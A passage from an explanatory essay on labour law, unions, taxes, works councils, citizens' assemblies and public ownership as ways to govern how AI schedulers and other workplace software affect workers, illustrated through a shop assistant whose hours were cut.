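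American discrimination law may reach beyond employers to the vendors of their software. Derek Mobley, who says screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued its vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory prevails, vendors will have a strong reason to test their products for bias. That would not help Joan, who lost her hours because of her sales figures.

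Lawmakers can also make employers pay for a particular practice. Since 2017, Seattle has required large retail and restaurant chains to post rotas two weeks ahead, pay extra for late changes, and offer new hours to existing staff before hiring anyone. Kristen Harknett, Daniel Schneider and Véronique Irwin compared workers there with similar workers in other cities and found that, after the law took effect, Seattle's workers had more predictable shifts, slept better and suffered less hardship. The law applies whether a manager or an AI system draws up the rota, and enforcing it doesn't require inspecting the software. However, it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of hours.

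Taxes could influence whether firms help workers or replace them. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. If $2 of the $20 that the retailer pays for a cutter's time is payroll tax, removing the tax would lower the cost to $18. The $19 cutting machine would no longer save money, and the retailer would buy the software that helps the cutter instead. The $5 machine would still be far cheaper than the cutter, so a modest tax cut would mainly discourage so-so automation.

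In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent, but no country has tested this. A tax on AI that replaces workers would be harder to run, because officials would have to distinguish such AI from AI that helps workers. GitHub Copilot, for example, would have been hard to classify.

Some legal scholars, including Jack Balkin of Yale, want digital companies to owe their users a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients. A booking assistant that pushed a flight at twice the price would probably break such a duty. Some evidence from financial advice suggests that these duties work. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi used differences between American states' laws to study sales of annuities, a retirement product, and found that a duty of loyalty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage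 point.

Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its directors must serve shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. A statute could resolve this conflict by putting the duty to users first. Joan's case is harder because she never uses the scheduler, so a duty to its users would not cover her. A duty of loyalty might cover her questions to the retailer's chatbot, but only if the law treated her as the client instead of the retailer.

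### Union contracts

Hollywood's writers won the best-known union contract on AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike, according to Rutgers SMLR, a school of labour relations. The contract allows AI but does not count AI-generated text as literary material, so a studio cannot generate a first draft and then pay a writer the lower fee for rewriting it. Studios also cannot force writers to use AI, and must tell them when material they are given was generated by AI. The union can still challenge the use of its members' scripts to train AI (DLA Piper, 2023). Like the payroll tax cut, much of this makes it less profitable to replace people.

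Video-game performers won contract terms on AI in 2025 after striking for more than ten months. Game companies now need a performer's consent to create a digital replica. Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike, which prevents companies from using strikers' own voices to break it.

The gains in 2026 look smaller. According to the Writers Guild's summary (WGA), its new contract preserves the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment for writers. The summary mentions no right to refuse the licence. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

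Actors approved a contract with studios and streamers in June. Union leaders say it protects actors against synthetic performers (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). More than 90 per cent of votes were in favour, though only about 19 per cent of members voted. The contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time to fix terms on AI.

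Few workers could copy the writers, because only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and most would be easier to replace during a five-month strike. Even for writers, a contract can govern how studios use AI without protecting the number of jobs. The Guild says in its summary that the industry has shrunk, which has reduced the number of jobs and strained the Guild's health fund.

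### Works councils and board seats

German employees can get a say over technology without striking. In any workplace with at least five permanent staff, they can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement to distribute working hours or use technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. If Joan worked in Germany and her colleagues had elected a council, it could refuse to approve the scheduler's rota, but it might side with the strongest sellers instead of her.

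A German reform in August 1994 provides the best evidence on the common objection that worker power deters investment and slows the spread of technology. Until then, new stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The reform exempted new companies with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with worker directors had more capital per worker and outsourced less of their work.

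But the worker directors did not raise pay, and capital's share of income rose. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found something similar in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Productivity and investment rose slightly, and job quality improved a little at most. Interviews suggested that the representatives helped the two sides share information but gave workers little extra power. Both studies contradict the fear that giving workers a say blocks technology. But the representatives could not outvote the owners in either country, and the results give little reason to hope that a few board seats will change whom technology serves.

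Consulting workers on the shop floor may do more to improve daily working life. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, describe an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to show how often this would happen. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation alone is too weak, because telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence. They want collective bargaining to cover a system's design as well as its introduction.

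### Laws on automated management and dismissal

The EU's main law on algorithmic management is the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps. It presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that platforms must also tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and that only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private channel for organising.

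Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, and only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Unions warn that some of the other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

Mistaken dismissals are common enough for human review to matter. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Regulators can also impose large penalties, such as the €825 million fine Dutch regulators gave Uber in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

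A right to contest decisions is less useful to workers who cannot see those decisions. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a freelancer who stays on a platform for months while clients gradually stop sending invitations. A low search ranking may be the cause, but the freelancer has no dismissal to appeal against. Joan is in a similar position because the retailer offered her fewer shifts without ever dismissing her.

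She would also fall outside the directive because she does not work through an app. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that neither the directive, the EU's AI Act nor its data-protection law covers every such tool in ordinary employment. A scheduler could comply with data-protection rules and still share out the hours unfairly. The European Commission's executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hopes the Commission will adopt a Quality Jobs Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management.

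In the United States, California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill SB 7 in 2025, partly because he considered its notification rules unfocused, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. On 30 September 2026 he signed a revised version, SB 947. The law is narrower than a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is how ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) described it.

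Under SB 947, an employer cannot discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on the output of an automated system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer may still rely mainly on software if a person corroborates the result. The employer must then tell the worker about the software and, on request, describe the worker's data that the software used.

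Such a check could be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. If a driving app marks someone down for braking hard to avoid a collision, the braking record will confirm the score. The civil penalty is also only $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $100 of a manager's time and the penalty is the only cost of a violation, skipping the review saves the employer money whenever the chance of being caught is below one in five. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order an employer to take a worker back, which may be a stronger deterrent.

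Other Californian bills signed the same day set limits that no human reviewer can waive. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists bans on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions. A ban like the second might cover the kind of software that scores the tone of calls in British call centres.

| Law | Main requirement | Status | Effect on Joan's hours |
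|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decides on suspension and dismissal | Four countries met the 2026 deadline | None, since she does not work through an app |
| California SB 7 | Notices and limits on automated decisions | Vetoed in 2025 | At most, a notice about the software |
| California SB 947 | A human check before discipline or dismissal | Applies from July 2027 | None, unless the cut counts as discipline |
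| Illinois HB 3773 | No discriminatory use of AI; notice to staff | In force since January 2026 | None, unless the scheduler discriminates |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Precautions against discrimination by high-risk AI | Vetoed in March 2025 | None |
| Seattle's scheduling law | Advance notice and pay for late changes | In force since 2017 | Extra pay for late changes and an earlier chance at new hours |

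Seattle's law, the oldest of these, would help Joan most, though it does not mention AI. It regulates the rota itself, while the newer laws mostly regulate how an employer uses software to reach a decision.

### Citizens' assemblies and delegated votes

Kasy wants the people AI affects to choose its objectives, and he suggests two ways to organise this besides ordinary elections. One is a citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lot, like a jury, that hears evidence and deliberates before deciding. The other is "liquid democracy", in which everybody has an equal vote on every question but can lend it to someone they trust, for one subject or for all, and take it back at any time. He also suggests extending democracy to workplaces and schools.

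Kasy thinks citizens can control AI without understanding neural networks, because they would only decide what an algorithm should pursue. He gave the example of university admissions in a talk that Geyiktepe summarised for Harvard's Kennedy School. An algorithm could favour the highest test scores, social mobility or redress for past injustices, and people can choose between these goals without knowing how to program.

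Citizens' assemblies have handled difficult questions before. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters backed removing the constitutional ban a year later. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. For this reason, Kasy wants participation to be more than consultation, so an assembly would need legal power over the companies or agencies concerned.

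In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The model was about as capable as a comparable one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and less biased on one test. The public's role was only consultative, since Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored the results.

Germany's Pirate Party tried liquid democracy on a smaller scale, and some members collected large numbers of votes delegated by others. A 2015 study by Kling and colleagues found that these "super-voters" had a lot of potential power but usually voted with the majority. But a party of volunteers may be a poor guide to a vote on AI, because companies with billions of dollars at stake would have strong reason to try to win over the people holding the most votes.

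### Cooperative and public ownership

O'Neill and colleagues propose changing who owns AI companies and the firms that use them. They favour worker cooperatives and nonprofit businesses, and want societies to govern AI as a commons, a shared resource that nobody controls alone.

If the sales staff owned the shop, they would count both its profits and their own losses. System A would leave them $40,000 a year worse off, B $75,000 better off and C $20,000 better off, so they would choose B without a tax or law to make them. Some evidence suggests that cooperatives do behave differently from conventional firms. Ben Craig and John Pencavel studied plywood mills in the American Northwest and found that when prices fell, cooperatives mostly cut pay while conventional mills cut jobs. Joan might still lose out, because a majority of strong sellers could vote to keep the best hours for themselves.

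Staff ownership of AI developers would help her less. If OpenAI's employees owned the whole company, its engineers would become richer and more powerful, but the retailer would still set the scheduler's target. Because AI affects far more people than its makers employ, O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre that European governments fund jointly.

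In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public AI model, with its weights, training code and full details of its training data. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Anyone can check how they did it, so a public body that adopts Apertus does not have to trust a company's account of what went into the model.

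Its scale shows what public laboratories are up against. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at six operations per parameter per token. For the larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, released two months earlier, or roughly 80 times as many. An AI laboratory with CERN's budget of well over a billion Swiss francs a year could not keep up with Anthropic, which has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The governments behind it would have to spend far more.

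A public laboratory can still be useful without leading the field. A benefits agency can answer most questions with a model a year behind the best, and drawing up a fair rota takes very little AI. Public bodies can also adapt open-weight models for as long as companies keep publishing them. The shortage of computing power matters much more if the aim is to influence how the most powerful systems behave. A modest public laboratory would have little say over those systems, and governments might achieve more by regulating the companies that build them.

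### Aligning institutions along with the models

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that institutions need aligning at the same time as AI systems. They describe how what a person wants can get lost as it passes through a chain of organisations. For example, someone joins a social network to find meaningful connection, the company measures this as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue.

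They blame this partly on crude ways of recording what people want. A list of preferences does not show which are addictions and which are commitments, and a principle in plain text can be too vague to settle a new case. They propose "thick models of value", which also record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values.

In one method, a chatbot interviews people about what they would consider in a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge which of the resulting values is wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. The result is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but none of the participants stood to lose income.

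Edelman and colleagues also suggest "market intermediaries", AI agents that would negotiate for thousands of consumers at once and pay suppliers according to how much they improved their customers' lives. An AI company would then earn more by helping its users than by keeping them online. The scheme depends on a measure of a good life that suppliers cannot manipulate, and nobody has developed one. Somebody would also have to pay the intermediary, which again raises the question of whose interests it would serve.

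The proposal is particularly weak in disputes about pay. One version of its method leaves out goals that are merely a means to something else, such as "acquiring wealth". Joan wants more hours because she needs to pay the rent. An interviewer might record her underlying value as security and the retailer's as building a good business. Even if each sincerely respected the other's value, they would still disagree about who should get the money. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", so it is too early to say whether later versions could handle such a conflict.

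### Objections to public control

Governments can use AI against their own citizens. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and used a risk model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after many families had spent years in debt. No company's profits were at stake, and the officials responsible answered to an elected parliament.

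*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) proposes stronger limits on the state. It draws on early modern Protestant political thought, in which rulers needed the consent of the communities they governed. Representative bodies would have to authorise any public use of algorithms, and local institutions such as tenants' councils could refuse it. Individuals could also refuse systems that intrude on their conscience, without first proving harm. This would make abuse harder, but it could let a local majority block a system that protects a minority. The proposal applies to public power, so it would not give Joan a right to refuse the retailer's scheduler.

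Majorities can also harm minorities through an ordinary vote. Suppose the shop's 20 assistants and 10,000 customers vote on whether to replace the old rota with system A, which would save each customer $1 a year but lose each assistant $7,000. If people vote purely for themselves, A wins by 10,000 votes to 20, even though the customers gain only $10,000 in total and the assistants lose $140,000. No voting method completely avoids the difficulties that Arrow identified, but a guaranteed minimum of hours would limit what the majority could take. An assembly might also choose better than a mass vote, because its members would have to listen to the assistants before deciding.

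Workers who are given control may use it at the expense of other people. California now requires businesses to provide a human customer-service representative within 15 minutes of a request, a rule that a communications union sponsored and many customers will probably like. But another new law stops California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, which protects lecturers even if students would learn more from AI.

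The unemployed have even less influence over such agreements. Companies that bought Copilot hired fewer junior programmers but did not dismiss more programmers, so a union contract that banned dismissals would have protected existing staff but not the applicants they didn't hire. A citizens' assembly drawn from the whole population would include some of these applicants, but very few people who had ever worked shifts assigned by software, which is a reason to combine assemblies with works councils.
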